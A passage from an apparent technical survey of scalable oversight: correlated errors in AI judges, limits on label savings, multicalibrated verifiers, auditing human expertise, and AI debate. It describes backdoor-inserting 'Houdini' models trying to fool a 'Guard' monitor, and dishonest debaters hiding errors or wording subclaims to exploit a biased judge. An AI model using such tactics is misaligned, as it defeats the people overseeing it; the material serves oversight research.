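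These percentages measure how often the Guard won, which differs from how often it detected an attack. In Backdoor Code, a Houdini also loses if its altered program fails the original tests. More capable Houdinis won more often because they produced working backdoors more often, but those backdoors were no better at deceiving the Guard. A debate judge who guesses between two answers wins half of its games, so 51.7% is close to chance. The results also don't show how many errors remain when a Guard reports none.

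### Why shared errors remove the advantage

A judge that answers each question itself and rejects any answer that differs from its own will miss a wrong answer whenever it makes the same mistake. How much this matters depends on how much the judge's errors overlap with those of the model it checks, which can't be determined from the two models' accuracies alone.

In the next table, each question has two possible answers, and the stronger model is right on 90% of questions and the judge on 80%. Error consistency measures how often both models are right or both are wrong, beyond what chance would produce. If their errors were independent, they would both be right on 72% of questions and both be wrong on 2%, or 74% in total. If the observed total is c, error consistency is (c − 0.74)/(1 − 0.74).

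| Share of the stronger model's errors on which the judge is right | Error consistency | Share of rejected answers that are wrong | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (independent errors) | 0 | 31% | 0.054 |
| 50% | 0.23 | 25% | 0.030 |
| 12.5% | 0.52 | 10% | 0 |
| 0% | 0.62 | 0% | 0.010, in the wrong direction |

The judge has the same accuracy in every row. In the third row, the answers it rejects are wrong exactly as often as answers in general. In the last row, the judge is wrong wherever the stronger model is wrong, so every answer it rejects is correct. One could still use this judge as a test by trusting the rejected answers more, but one would need true labels to know that its verdicts should be reversed.

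Such a judge can also rank models in the wrong order. Suppose it answers 80 of 100 yes/no questions correctly, and two better models answer those same 80 correctly plus 5 and 10 more, respectively. The first model agrees with the judge on 95 questions (80 that both get right and 15 that both get wrong) and the second on 90, so the judge gives the more accurate model the lower score.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured the overlap with a refined form of error consistency. It counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probabilities the models give to each option. Nine judges, without seeing the answer key, marked 39 models' free-text answers to 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of hard questions in 14 subjects. The researchers used a multiple-choice version of the same questions to measure each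 model's true accuracy and its similarity to each judge.

All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this, because accurate models resemble accurate judges, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after Goel and colleagues controlled for it. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Qwen2.5-7B had the lower multiple-choice accuracy (41%, compared with 51%). If Qwen2.5-7B did about as well in free text, the judge marked at least half of its wrong answers as correct.

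The overlap in models' errors also grows with capability. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes, both on MMLU-Pro and on a second benchmark. Question difficulty explained little of the trend. But this comparison was between models of similar accuracy, so it doesn't measure how a weak judge's errors overlap with those of a much stronger model.

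Another experiment in the same paper comes closer. It paired supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with stronger models of 7 to 9 billion on 15 language tasks. On average, the supervisors were right on 79.2% of questions, and the stronger models, after training on true labels, were right on 86.3%. At least one of the two was right on 89.2%. So when the stronger model was wrong, the supervisor was right only about 21% of the time (2.9 of 13.7 percentage points). If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been about 79%.

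These averages roughly answer both questions about weak checkers, if we assume the models always chose between two answers. The two models disagreed on 12.9% of questions, and the stronger one was wrong in 22% of those cases, compared with 13.7% overall, so disagreement indicated errors better than chance. When the two agreed, the stronger model was still wrong 12.4% of the time, so agreement was almost no evidence that its answer was right.

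Adding more critics doesn't help with errors that they all miss. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) proves this for a group of critics with a common blind spot. For example, if 10% of a model's claims are wrong and the blind spot covers 40% of the wrong ones, 4% of all claims stay wrong however many such critics are added. Lowering that figure requires something that shrinks the blind spot, such as new evidence, human expertise, formal checks or a critic with independent training data.

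### How many true labels can a judge save?

An evaluator can have a judge mark a very large number of answers, obtain true labels for a few of them, and use those labels to estimate and subtract the judge's average error. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, this method can at best halve the number of true labels the evaluator needs.

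Let ρ be the correlation between whether an answer is correct and whether the judge accepts it, with each coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, n true labels can estimate the model's accuracy only as precisely as n/(1 − ρ²) labels would without a judge. Dorner and colleagues show that ρ² is at most 1/2 if the judge's verdicts are right at least half of the time but no more often than the model's answers. In that case, the judge can at most halve the number of true labels needed for a given precision.

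The limit can be illustrated with a model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and a judge that gives 10 wrong verdicts. The most informative such judge rejects all 10 wrong answers but also 10 correct ones, so half of its rejections are false alarms. Its ρ² is 0.44, which reduces the number of true labels needed by a factor of 1.8. Estimating the model's accuracy to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes about 3,460 true labels without the judge and 1,920 with it. Other judges with 10 wrong verdicts save fewer labels, and one that accepts every answer saves none, although 90% of its verdicts are right.

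The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- Each answer is simply right or wrong, and the evaluator wants the model's average score.
- She picks the answers to label at random and doesn't know the judge's error rates in advance.
- Her method must give the right result on average, whatever those rates are.
- The judge is right about the answers no more often than the model is right about the questions.

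The last assumption fails when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. If the judge makes only a fraction k as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises to 2/k, so a judge that makes a tenth as many could in principle replace 95% of the labels. Dorner and colleagues prove that, for the standard correction method, the same factor-of-two limit holds when the judge gives probabilities instead of verdicts, under a matching condition on the judge's accuracy.

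In the experiments, the savings were usually smaller than the theorem allows. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with an answer key, the savings factor stayed below two except when the best judges of 2024 graded Llama-2-7B, a much weaker model. It also stayed below two on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 was the judge and experts' preferences between answers served as the ground truth. When Llama-3.1-405B was the judge and gave probabilities, the factor was below two for Claude 3.5, a stronger model, and slightly above two for Llama-3-70B, which was about 5% less accurate than the judge.

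In an audit of many subgroups, the same limit applies within each subgroup where the judge is no better than the model. It does not necessarily apply in subgroups where the model is unusually weak, which are the ones an auditor most wants to find. Dorner and colleagues tried splitting the questions into groups, but for the strongest models, using a judge still rarely saved more than half of the labels.

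Evaluators can also get around the limit if they know something about the judge's error rates beforehand. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds these rates into the estimate and lets them vary between groups of answers. In the simplest case, suppose a judge accepts 95% of correct answers, 60% of wrong ones and 91.5% of a new model's answers. The new model's accuracy is then (0.915 − 0.60)/(0.95 − 0.60) = 90%. But if the judge accepts 70% of this model's wrong answers, because they are harder to spot, the true accuracy is only 86%. In that case, an evaluator who used the rates measured on weaker models would overrate the new one.

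### Multicalibrated verifiers and judges

True labels can also improve the checker. Two papers from October 2026 multicalibrate a language model's confidence, treating each question-answer pair as a case.

In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) predicted whether answers from Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, were correct. They started from a rough confidence score and corrected it within groups based on the question's topic and groups based on the reasoning that the model wrote before answering, such as whether it expressed uncertainty, revised a claim or checked a step. Another language model sorted the reasoning into these groups.

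Overconfidence in some answers can cancel out underconfidence in others on the same topic, but grouping the answers by their reasoning can reveal both. Among computer-security answers with 70–80% confidence after correction by topic, average confidence was 76.1% and 74.7% were correct. When the reasoning had considered several plausible answers, 50.0% were correct, compared with 90.6% of the other 53 answers, although average confidence was about 76% in both groups.

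The table gives the average squared error of the confidence scores on held-out questions from four benchmarks.

| Groups used for the correction | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| One group with all answers | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topics | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Reasoning | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
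| Topics and reasoning | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Ordinary calibration brought most of the improvement. Adding the reasoning groups to the topics lowered the error by a further 4.5% to 15.0%, and on three of the four benchmarks the reasoning groups alone did better than the topics. However, the correction needs labelled answers from the same kind of questions, and each predictor did best on the benchmark that supplied its labels. The experiment also covered only one small model, so it provides no evidence that the method works on a model much stronger than its checker.

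*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) corrects judges that compare two answers. The judge was Muse-Glimmer-30B, an open model from Meta, which output its confidence that the first answer was better. The correction used MCGrad, Meta's tree-based method described earlier, without specifying which groups to protect. MCGrad's inputs were the judge's confidence and a compressed form of the difference between the two answers' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a text inside a language model.

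The researchers then measured the judge's errors in groups defined by three known biases: favouring an answer because of its position, because of its length, or because it came from the judge's own family of models. Across five data sets, the correction reduced these errors by a median of about 64% for position, 60% for length and 46% for model family. The judge's accuracy rose by about 4.6 percentage points on average, and from 63% to 69% on the largest data set. Naming the biased groups as extra inputs helped further, lowering the error for length by another 32% on average.

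In most of these data sets, the answer labeled true is the one that people preferred. A judge that predicts these preferences better is therefore not necessarily better at finding errors that people miss.

Like any test built on a model's features, this one misses errors that cancel out among comparisons with the same features. The paper proves that these errors can leave the judge off by as much as 50 percentage points within a group. Adding group membership as an input makes the error correctable, but someone has to identify the group first.

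Neither correction is guaranteed to work on a new model's answers. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) argues that when a judge's scores serve as rewards in training, they should stay calibrated as the trained model changes. This is difficult because training changes which answers the judge sees and, if the model improves, may leave mostly errors that are hard to spot. A developer who relies on such a judge would need new true labels during training to check whether its scores are still calibrated.

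## What if human experts know something that no test in the class can use?

A doctor who checks a risk prediction may also have met the patient. She may have learned that he takes blood thinners, or noticed that he looks ill, when neither fact is in the records that the predictor uses. No class of functions of those records, however large, can represent such side information. Alur and colleagues, who suggested modeling experts as circuits of limited complexity, also developed a way to check whether an expert adds anything to what a class of models can extract from the records. They sort the cases into sets within which the models cannot predict the outcome, then test whether the expert can.

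### Sets that the models cannot split

Let F be a class of models, each of which gives a case x a number f(x) between 0 and 1. A set S of cases is α-indistinguishable for F if, within S,

| Cov(f(x), y) | ≤ α for every f in F.

The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. When the covariance between output and outcome in S is close to zero for every model, a higher output from any of them is little evidence that a case in S will end in yes. A multicalibrated partition divides all cases into sets that each meet this condition. The sets can still differ greatly, with 5% of cases ending in yes in one and 80% in another.

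This is close to the guarantees in the earlier sections. Suppose a predictor gives every case in S the same probability, equal to the share of cases in S that end in yes. Then the covariance of f(x) and y in S equals the average of f(x) times the residual, so the predictor is multiaccurate for F within every set.

If F contains only a few models with yes/no outputs, two cases can go in the same group when each model gives the same answer to both. Each model's output is then constant within a group, so it has zero covariance with anything there. For a larger class, Alur and colleagues use a boosting algorithm similar to the audit-and-update loop. It builds a predictor h, and the partition groups cases with similar values of h. Within each group, no model in F can improve h by much.

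### What the expert's prediction is worth

Let ŷ be the expert's prediction, also between 0 and 1. Within each set, fit the straight line that best predicts the outcome from ŷ. The main theorem compares this line with the models. For every f in F and every set,

error of the line + 4·Cov(y, ŷ)² ≤ error of f + 2α,

where the errors are average squared errors and everything refers to cases in that set.

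For example, suppose half of the patients in a set have a disease, and a doctor's yes/no verdict is right for 70% of those who have it and 70% of those who don't. She correctly says yes for 35% of all patients, so the covariance is 0.35 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.10, and the guaranteed gain is 4 × 0.10² = 0.04. The line predicts 0.7 when she says yes and 0.3 when she says no, for an average squared error of 0.21. If α = 0.01, no model in F can have an error below 0.23 in this set.

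The proof compares both sides with a constant prediction, the average outcome in the set. This prediction's error is the variance of y, which is 0.25 in the example.

- Fitting a line lowers this error by Cov(y, ŷ)² divided by the variance of ŷ. A quantity between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/4, so the reduction is at least 4·Cov(y, ŷ)².
- A model f has an error of at least Var(y) + Var(f) − 2·Cov(f, y). Variances cannot be negative and the covariance is at most α, so f can beat the constant by at most 2α.

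The doctor does not need to be more accurate than the models. Her raw verdicts in the example are wrong 30% of the time, so their squared error is 0.30, which is worse than the constant's. The line turns them into a better prediction by weighting them according to how much signal they carry, with no weight where they carry none. The expert can also contribute in other forms, such as written notes, if some procedure turns them into a calibrated probability.

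The covariance is also the advantage of the test that accepts when the doctor says yes and the outcome is yes. In the example, this test accepts 35% of real records and 25% of records with outcomes drawn from the constant predictor, so its advantage within the set is 0.10. An expert whose covariance is well above α is therefore a checker that F fails to represent. Alur and colleagues prove a sharper statement for yes/no models. If the covariance exceeds √(α/2), then whichever single model in F we use, the expert's verdict still carries information about the outcome in that set once we know the model's output. At α = 0.01 the threshold is about 0.07, and the doctor's covariance of 0.10 exceeds it.

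### Side information or a rule outside the class

We can't tell from the covariance whether an expert has side information or only a better rule for the recorded features. In the XOR example, let F contain all models that read one feature. An expert who computes a XOR b is always right and has a covariance of 1/4. Someone who never looks at the features but has heard the outcome from a colleague is also always right and has the same covariance.

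The two explanations affect a certificate differently. If the expert only uses a better rule, the test class F is too small. Adding models that read two features would bring her rule into F, and an auditor could then find and correct the error using the same records.

Enlarging the test class F doesn't help when experts have information that is missing from the records. Suppose 1,000 patients have identical records and 300 of them die. A predictor that gives each patient a 30% risk is correct given the records, and it passes every test that uses only them. But a doctor can see that half of the patients look ill. Of those, 50% die, compared with 10% of the others. The test "looks ill and died" accepts 25% of patients with their real outcomes and 15% with outcomes drawn from the predictor. It therefore has an advantage of 0.10, even though nobody could improve the predictor without new information.

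The remedy is to record what the doctor saw, or to let the tests use her judgement as an extra feature. In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) describe a similar result by Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez, that a model assisting people who have information missing from its inputs should be multicalibrated with respect to their confidence. The certificate then covers only that doctor's stated confidence, and another doctor may notice different things.

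### Radiologists and X-rays

Alur and colleagues applied the method to eight algorithms from the leaderboard of a public competition for reading chest X-rays. Eight radiologists had labelled the 500 X-rays in the test set. The majority vote of five was treated as the correct label, and the other three were the experts being tested. The main task was to detect atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of the lung. Over all 500 images, the three radiologists did not differ significantly from the algorithms.

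All eight algorithms output "yes" on 148 of the images (29.6%). This set is perfectly indistinguishable for them because each gives the same output on every image in it. The published rates correspond to 106 patients with the condition and 42 without, which gives the counts in the table.

| Reader | Correct "no" (of 42) | Missed cases (of 106) | Right overall | 4·Cov² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each algorithm | 0 | 0 | 71.6% | 0 |
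| Radiologist 1 | 18 (42.9%) | 17 (16.0%) | 72.3% | 0.012 |
| Radiologist 2 | 20 (47.6%) | 29 (27.4%) | 65.5% | 0.007 |
| Radiologist 3 | 8 (19.0%) | 7 (6.6%) | 72.3% | 0.003 |

All three radiologists answered "no" more often for patients without the condition than for patients with it, which the algorithms could not do. But simply replacing the algorithms' answers with a radiologist's would gain little. The first radiologist, for example, corrected 18 false alarms but missed 17 real cases. The guaranteed gains are also small compared with the constant prediction's squared error of 0.203.

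The sample also has only 42 negatives, so a 95% confidence interval for the first radiologist's 42.9% runs from about 29% to 58%. Results were similar for two of four other conditions, and the remaining two had too little data to tell.

The radiologists saw only the X-ray, so Alur and colleagues regard the result as a lower bound on what a doctor who has met the patient could add. But the ground truth in this study was itself a vote of radiologists, so part of the signal may be reading habits that radiologists share. The analysis also used only the algorithms' yes/no answers. Their underlying scores might already separate some of the patients whom the radiologists told apart, in which case a stricter cutoff would recover part of the gain without human help.

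### Guessing who escaped

A second experiment used a much larger class F, which contained every regression tree with at most five levels of splits. The task was to predict from a photograph of a group that had just tried to solve an escape-room puzzle whether the group had succeeded. Four cohorts of people made predictions after seeing zero, four, eight or twelve labelled examples. The algorithms received 33 features of each photograph, such as the number of people, their ages and whether they were smiling.

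The predictor that Alur and colleagues built from these trees was right on 72.2% of new photographs, compared with 67.3% for the best cohort of people. Its predictions were either exactly 0, between 0 and 0.1, or at least 0.9. Within each of these three groups, the guesses of all four cohorts were still correlated with the outcome.

People could see the whole photograph, including expressions and postures that the 33 features leave out, so side information is a natural explanation. Another is that people used a rule outside F, since deeper trees might find more in the same features. The predictor was also badly overconfident. If predictions this close to 0 or 1 had been calibrated, at least 90% of them would have been right. The groups may therefore not have been indistinguishable on new photographs, even to shallow trees, and Alur and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot always verify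 indistinguishability. A better-fitted tree might have captured some of what people added.

### Patients with identical records

To isolate side information, one can compare patients whose recorded features are the same, because no function of the features can treat them differently. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, turned this into a statistical test:

1. Pair up patients with identical features, or features as similar as possible.
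2. In each pair, swap the experts' two decisions with probability 1/2 and leave the outcomes in place.
3. Repeat this many times, and count how often the swapped decisions match the outcomes at least as well as the real ones did.

If the experts know nothing relevant beyond the features, swapping their decisions makes no difference on average. If the real decisions almost always do better than the swapped ones, the experts must have used something beyond the features.

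The study covered 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three American hospitals with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors decided whether to admit them. The features were the nine inputs to the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, a standard measure of risk that includes blood pressure and haemoglobin but not whether the patient takes blood thinners. An outcome counted as adverse if the patient needed an urgent intervention, died within 30 days, or went home and returned to hospital within 30 days.

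The doctors did poorly on accuracy alone. They admitted 86% of patients, although only about 42% had an adverse outcome, and 55% of their decisions were right. Admitting only patients with a score above 7 would have been right for 79%. But that rule would have sent home 27% of the patients who had an adverse outcome, while the doctors sent home only about 1% of them.

The test nevertheless gave strong evidence of side information. Of 1,000 pairs of patients with identical features, 44 differed in both the doctors' decisions and the outcomes. In 42 of those 44, the doctors had admitted the patient who later had the adverse outcome and sent the other one home. If each of the 44 were a fair coin flip, 42 or more would come out this way about once in 18 billion tries.

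An effect can be small even when the evidence for it is strong. The same counts imply an average covariance of about 0.02 among patients with identical features (half of the 40-pair surplus, divided by 1,000). So for these 2,000 patients, the test "admitted, with an adverse outcome" would have an advantage of about 0.02 against even the best possible predictor that uses only the nine features. A test that accepts whenever the decision matches the outcome would have twice that advantage. Such doctors would invalidate a certificate at ε = 0.01 but might not invalidate one at ε = 0.05.

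Being in hospital may itself make an urgent intervention more likely, which would link admission to adverse outcomes even if the doctors had no special insight. This could also explain some of the 42 pairs. Alur and colleagues argue that the problem is limited here, because a different specialist usually decides on the intervention and the data include patients who were sent home and came back. The method also needs many pairs of near-identical patients, which are rare when the features are images or long records.

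### From a signal to a better decision

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) applied the partition method to the same patients in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*. F now contained regression trees up to three levels deep that could split on the nine features and the score. The resulting partition had seven sets, and among 724 held-out patients, the doctors' decisions were still informative within these sets. But adding the decisions to the prediction lowered the squared error only from 0.1442 to 0.1362, which was not statistically significant.

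A hospital can also use the seven sets to divide the work, by admitting everyone in a set, discharging everyone in it or leaving the decision to the doctor. One such policy automates 86% of decisions. It admits 53.6% of the patients who don't need admission, down from 77.0%, and 97.4% of those who do, which is below the 99% that clinical guidelines require. The paper selected and evaluated the attractive policies on the same 724 patients, so they may perform worse on new ones.

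More recent work explains why side information may not lead to better decisions. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measures how much an ideal decision-maker would gain from seeing the human's decision as well as the AI's prediction. Real teams often gain less than this upper limit. The paper cites a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and others, in which human-AI teams did worse on average than the better of the two alone. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows in a theoretical model that an informative AI signal can make people's decisions worse, depending on how far it overlaps with what they already know and how they misjudge it.

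Delegating cases to the expert also has a limit. Nalisnick and colleagues argue that a system that assigns each case to a person or a model must identify where each is better, which is impossible when the person relies on information the system can't observe. In the example of the 1,000 identical records, the system can learn that the doctor is worth consulting about such patients, but it can't learn which of them look ill without asking her about every one.

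### People who follow advice selectively

A test class can describe either how people judge cases or when they use a predictor. Suppose one doctor ignores a risk score for patients with high blood pressure, and another ignores it for patients over 65. The score matters only for the remaining patients, who differ between the two doctors, so the best model for one doctor may not be the best for the other.

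Alur and colleagues represent each doctor by a compliance rule π, where π(x) = 1 if she follows the advice on case x and 0 if she doesn't. Let Π be a class of such rules, for example all shallow decision trees. The theorem requires a partition whose sets are α-indistinguishable both for the rules in Π and for every product f(x)π(x) of a model and a rule. Predict the average outcome in each set. Then for every rule π and every model f, among the cases in a set on which the doctor follows the advice,

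error of the set average ≤ error of f + 6α / (share of the set's cases on which she follows it).

The same predictions are therefore nearly as good for each doctor as the best model in F chosen for her alone. With α = 0.001, if a doctor follows the advice on half of the cases in a set, the squared error is at most 0.012 higher than that model's. If she follows it on only 5%, the bound is 0.12, which guarantees very little.

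The proof uses both conditions on the partition. Because π hardly covaries with the outcome, the cases on which she follows the advice have nearly the same average outcome as the whole set. The product f(x)π(x) also hardly covaries with the outcome, so f cannot predict outcomes in those cases much better than their average does.

The rules by which doctors decide when to follow advice must be restricted to a class Π. If doctors could follow advice in any pattern, one of them might follow it exactly where it is wrong, and a constant prediction would serve her better. Only a predictor that equals the true probabilities is safe from this. Assuming that the rules in Π are simple is more plausible than assuming that medical judgement follows simple rules, because a doctor can have a crude policy about when to trust a score and still make subtle diagnoses.

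But the theorem assumes that compliance depends only on the recorded features. Suppose the doctor with the 1,000 identical records follows the 30% prediction only for patients who look well. Of those patients, 10% die, so the prediction overstates the risk by 20 percentage points in the cases where she relies on it. Adding more rules to Π would not prevent this, because no rule in Π can depend on how a patient looks.

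## How does AI debate use indistinguishability without treating the human as the test class?

In AI debate, two AI systems argue about a question too hard for a person to settle, and a person judges the argument. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way to train AI systems. The debaters break the question into smaller ones until the judge only has to answer one she can check directly. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) gives an example in which one AI writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. They might narrow their dispute to which version of a library the program uses, which the judge can look up without understanding the rest.

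The doctors in the last section could act as tests because their judgements helped to tell real outcomes from drawn ones. The theory of debate instead models the human as an oracle, a function that returns yes or no to any short question and whose answers count as correct. A procedure with limited time, such as a written set of instructions, determines which questions she is asked. In the terms of the earlier sections, her answers are the outcomes, and one of the debaters supplies the tests.

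The judge may need to inspect only a few bits of a debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a circuit with s gates can compute the answer, log₂ s + 3 bits are enough, or about 23 bits for a million gates. This count excludes the debaters' own effort, which is the source of a problem in the original form of debate.

### The obfuscated arguments problem

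In that form, one debater splits a claim into subclaims, and the opponent picks one to attack. A dishonest debater can exploit this by splitting an easy question into parts that neither side can resolve. Beth Barnes described the problem in *Debate update* in 2020, after experiments with human debaters and judges. Dishonest debaters could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate.

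For example, suppose x is the product of two secret primes with 300 digits each. A fast test shows that x is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors on an ordinary computer. The dishonest debater claims that x is prime, divides the numbers from 2 to the square root of x into ten ranges, and claims that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters know that exactly one of these ten claims is false, but neither knows which. If the opponent picks a range at random and the debaters repeat the process within that range, the chance of still being on the false branch after five rounds is 1 in 100,000, so the judge would almost always end up looking at a true claim.

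An earlier protocol avoided the problem by making the debaters write a complete argument that a person could check. For a complex question, that argument may be far too long to write.

### Prover-estimator debate

In the debate protocol of Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, a debater called the prover makes claims and splits them up. Its opponent, the estimator, only assigns probabilities and no longer has to find the error.

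1. The prover answers the main question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes. The prover says whether this probability is too low, too high or about right.
2. The prover splits the claim into subclaims. A rule fixed in advance, such as a majority vote, determines the answer to the claim from the answers to the subclaims.
3. The estimator gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
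4. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether its probability is too low, too high or about right. This subclaim becomes the next claim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, the judge answers the last claim directly.

The score depends on whether the estimator's probabilities are consistent with each other. If it gave a claim 30%, but its probabilities for the subclaims imply 70%, a prover that said "too low" earns 0.4 on average, and one that said "too high" loses 0.4. In the last round, the judge's answer, 1 or 0, replaces the implied probability. The estimator loses whatever the prover earns, and the stakes grow by a fixed factor each round. The prover also gets a small base reward if its answer to the main question matches a yes or no sampled at random using the estimator's first probability.

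In the prime-number example, the estimator can defend itself by giving each of the ten claims a probability of 90%, which doesn't require finding the factor. If the prover picks a claim at random and says "too low", it gains 0.1 when the claim is true, which happens nine times out of ten, and loses 0.9 when the claim is false. Its average gain is zero, and the same is true if it says "too high".

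The estimator can't treat the ten claims as independent, though. That would imply a 35% chance (0.9^10) that all ten are true, which the estimator can rule out because x is not prime. It has to assign probabilities to whole patterns of answers, in this case 10% to each of the ten patterns with exactly one false claim.

### The prover as the test class

The prover's choice of a subclaim and a direction is a test, with weight +1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". The prover's average reward is the correlation between this weight and the estimator's residual. So if the estimator's probabilities are outcome indistinguishable for tests built from the prover, pointing to errors earns the prover almost no reward on average. The test class consists of every function a small circuit can compute with a few calls to the prover. These tests also take the estimator's probabilities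 as input, which corresponds to sample access.

Suppose the prover is good at finding safe ranges, and the claims it picks are true 97% of the time. Against an estimator that assigns 90% to every claim, it scores 0.07 on average by answering "too low". But the estimator can also run the prover, see which claim it picks, raise that claim's probability to 97% and lower the other nine to about 89%. This is one step of the audit-and-update loop, with the prover as the auditor. The proof repeats such steps until no test built from the prover has an advantage above some small δ.

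As with other predictors at this access level, the resulting predictor's size doesn't depend on how hard the true answers are to compute. Ignoring constant factors, the estimator needs to run about 4^q/δ² tests, where q is the number of subclaims per round. At δ = 0.01, that is 640,000 tests for three subclaims and about 10 billion for ten. The number grows quickly because q subclaims have 2^q possible patterns of answers. The two debaters' efforts are therefore comparable only in that, for fixed q and δ, the estimator's work is a fixed multiple of the prover's, and that multiple can be very large.

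Nobody can run this loop in practice, because each step needs the true answers. The proof shows that a good estimator of limited size exists, and training would have to find it.

The 2025 version of the paper turns this into two guarantees. Let c be the base reward and ε and η be small tolerances.

- **Soundness:** for every prover, some estimator keeps the prover's average reward to at most c times the share of questions it answers correctly, plus η.
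- **Completeness:** an honest prover that can answer all the subclaims, and whose arguments are stable, earns at least (1 − ε)c on nearly every question, whatever the estimator does.

With c = 0.001, ε = 0.01 and η = 0.00002, a prover that answers 20% of questions wrongly gets an average reward of at most 0.00082 against the right estimator, while an honest prover gets at least 0.00099 on nearly every question. Training for reward should therefore favour honesty. But the estimator's strategy may depend on the prover's, so training has to let the estimator adapt to each prover. The soundness guarantee also holds only on average over questions.

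### Stability and its correction

Completeness requires that an honest prover can expose an estimator that is wrong about the main claim. For example, a claim might rest on a majority of nine pieces of evidence, all of them sound. An estimator that gives the claim only a 20% probability is off by 0.8. To be consistent, it must also assign an 80% probability to at least five of the nine pieces being unsound. Its average error per piece is then at least 0.8 × 5/9 ≈ 0.44, so the prover can pick a piece with at least that much error.

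If the claim needs all nine pieces, the estimator's error can be much harder to detect. The estimator can assign an 80% chance that one piece, chosen at random, fails, and be off by only 0.09 on each. After three such rounds, the remaining error may be as small as 0.001, compared with 0.14 under majority voting. An argument is stable if small errors about the subclaims cannot add up to a large error about the claim.

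The first preprint's formal definition of stability contained an error. It required that if estimates were off by less than ε on every subclaim, whatever the answers to the earlier subclaims, the resulting error on the main claim would stay below ρε, with ρ less than 1. The corrected version of July 2026 instead uses the overall probability of each subclaim, which allows errors to occur together. The number ρ is now the largest factor by which an error can grow from the subclaims to the main claim.

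Suppose the estimator can be off by up to 10 percentage points on each of the nine sound pieces. If that limit holds whatever the earlier answers were, the majority fails less than 0.1% of the time. If it holds only for the overall probabilities, the estimator's predicted failures can come in groups of five, and the majority fails up to 18% of the time. Majority voting can therefore amplify errors. The soundness guarantee doesn't rely on stability, so a bad definition of stability can make honest provers lose but doesn't help dishonest ones.

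Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) show in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that this kind of stability is equivalent to a limit on fractional block sensitivity, which complexity theorists already used to study how many inputs one must check to verify an answer. The table gives the fractional block sensitivity of several arguments.

| Rule and situation | ρ |
|---|---|
| Majority of nine, all true | 1.8 |
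| Majority, two thirds true | 4 |
| Majority of 99, 50 true | 50 |
| All n must be true | n |

In the third row, each of the 50 true subclaims is decisive, so the argument is almost as fragile as one in which every step must hold.

### What the guarantees leave open

A correct argument can be unstable, as many mathematical proofs are, and an estimator can then defeat an honest prover by giving every step a slightly low probability. Commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's (2025) summary of the protocol, *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Barnes pointed out that her original examples remain unsolved. Her problem was to distinguish honest but unstable arguments from obfuscated ones, whereas the new protocol guards against obfuscated arguments by excluding both kinds.

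One can make an argument stable by supporting each step with many independent pieces of evidence and taking a majority vote. But if nine studies all reuse the same faulty data, they will all be wrong, and so will the vote. The protocol doesn't check for independence, so safety depends on somebody knowing that the evidence is independent. Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open whether a human judge could tell.

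The guarantees also treat the judge's answers as the truth. If she always gets a certain kind of question wrong, a good estimator will predict her wrong answers, and both theorems can still hold. Her answers may also contradict one another. Charlie Steiner, another commenter, imagined a judge who finds claims with a negative tone improbable. Since the prover writes the subclaims, it could word them so that her answers are inconsistent, and then win whether the estimator matches her answers or stays consistent. Irving replied that systematic bias could make the result unsafe even if the judge answered every question in the tree.

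The estimator also has to be about as capable as the prover, because its defense relies on the prover's own abilities. Irving said the two should be the same model or similar ones, because a much stronger prover could make arguments that the estimator can't handle. Indistinguishability therefore protects one AI against another of similar strength. Debate deals with the gap between the AIs and the person only by splitting questions.

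According to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), a debater can behave honestly and still disclose undesirable information through the transcript.

### A protocol without estimates

Li and colleagues found a simpler protocol for the same stable problems. The first debater splits a claim into subclaims and states the answer to each. The opponent can object that the argument is too sensitive, and wins the debate if ρ exceeds an agreed limit. If it doesn't object, it draws one subclaim at random, using probabilities computed from the rule and the stated answers, and the debate continues with that subclaim.

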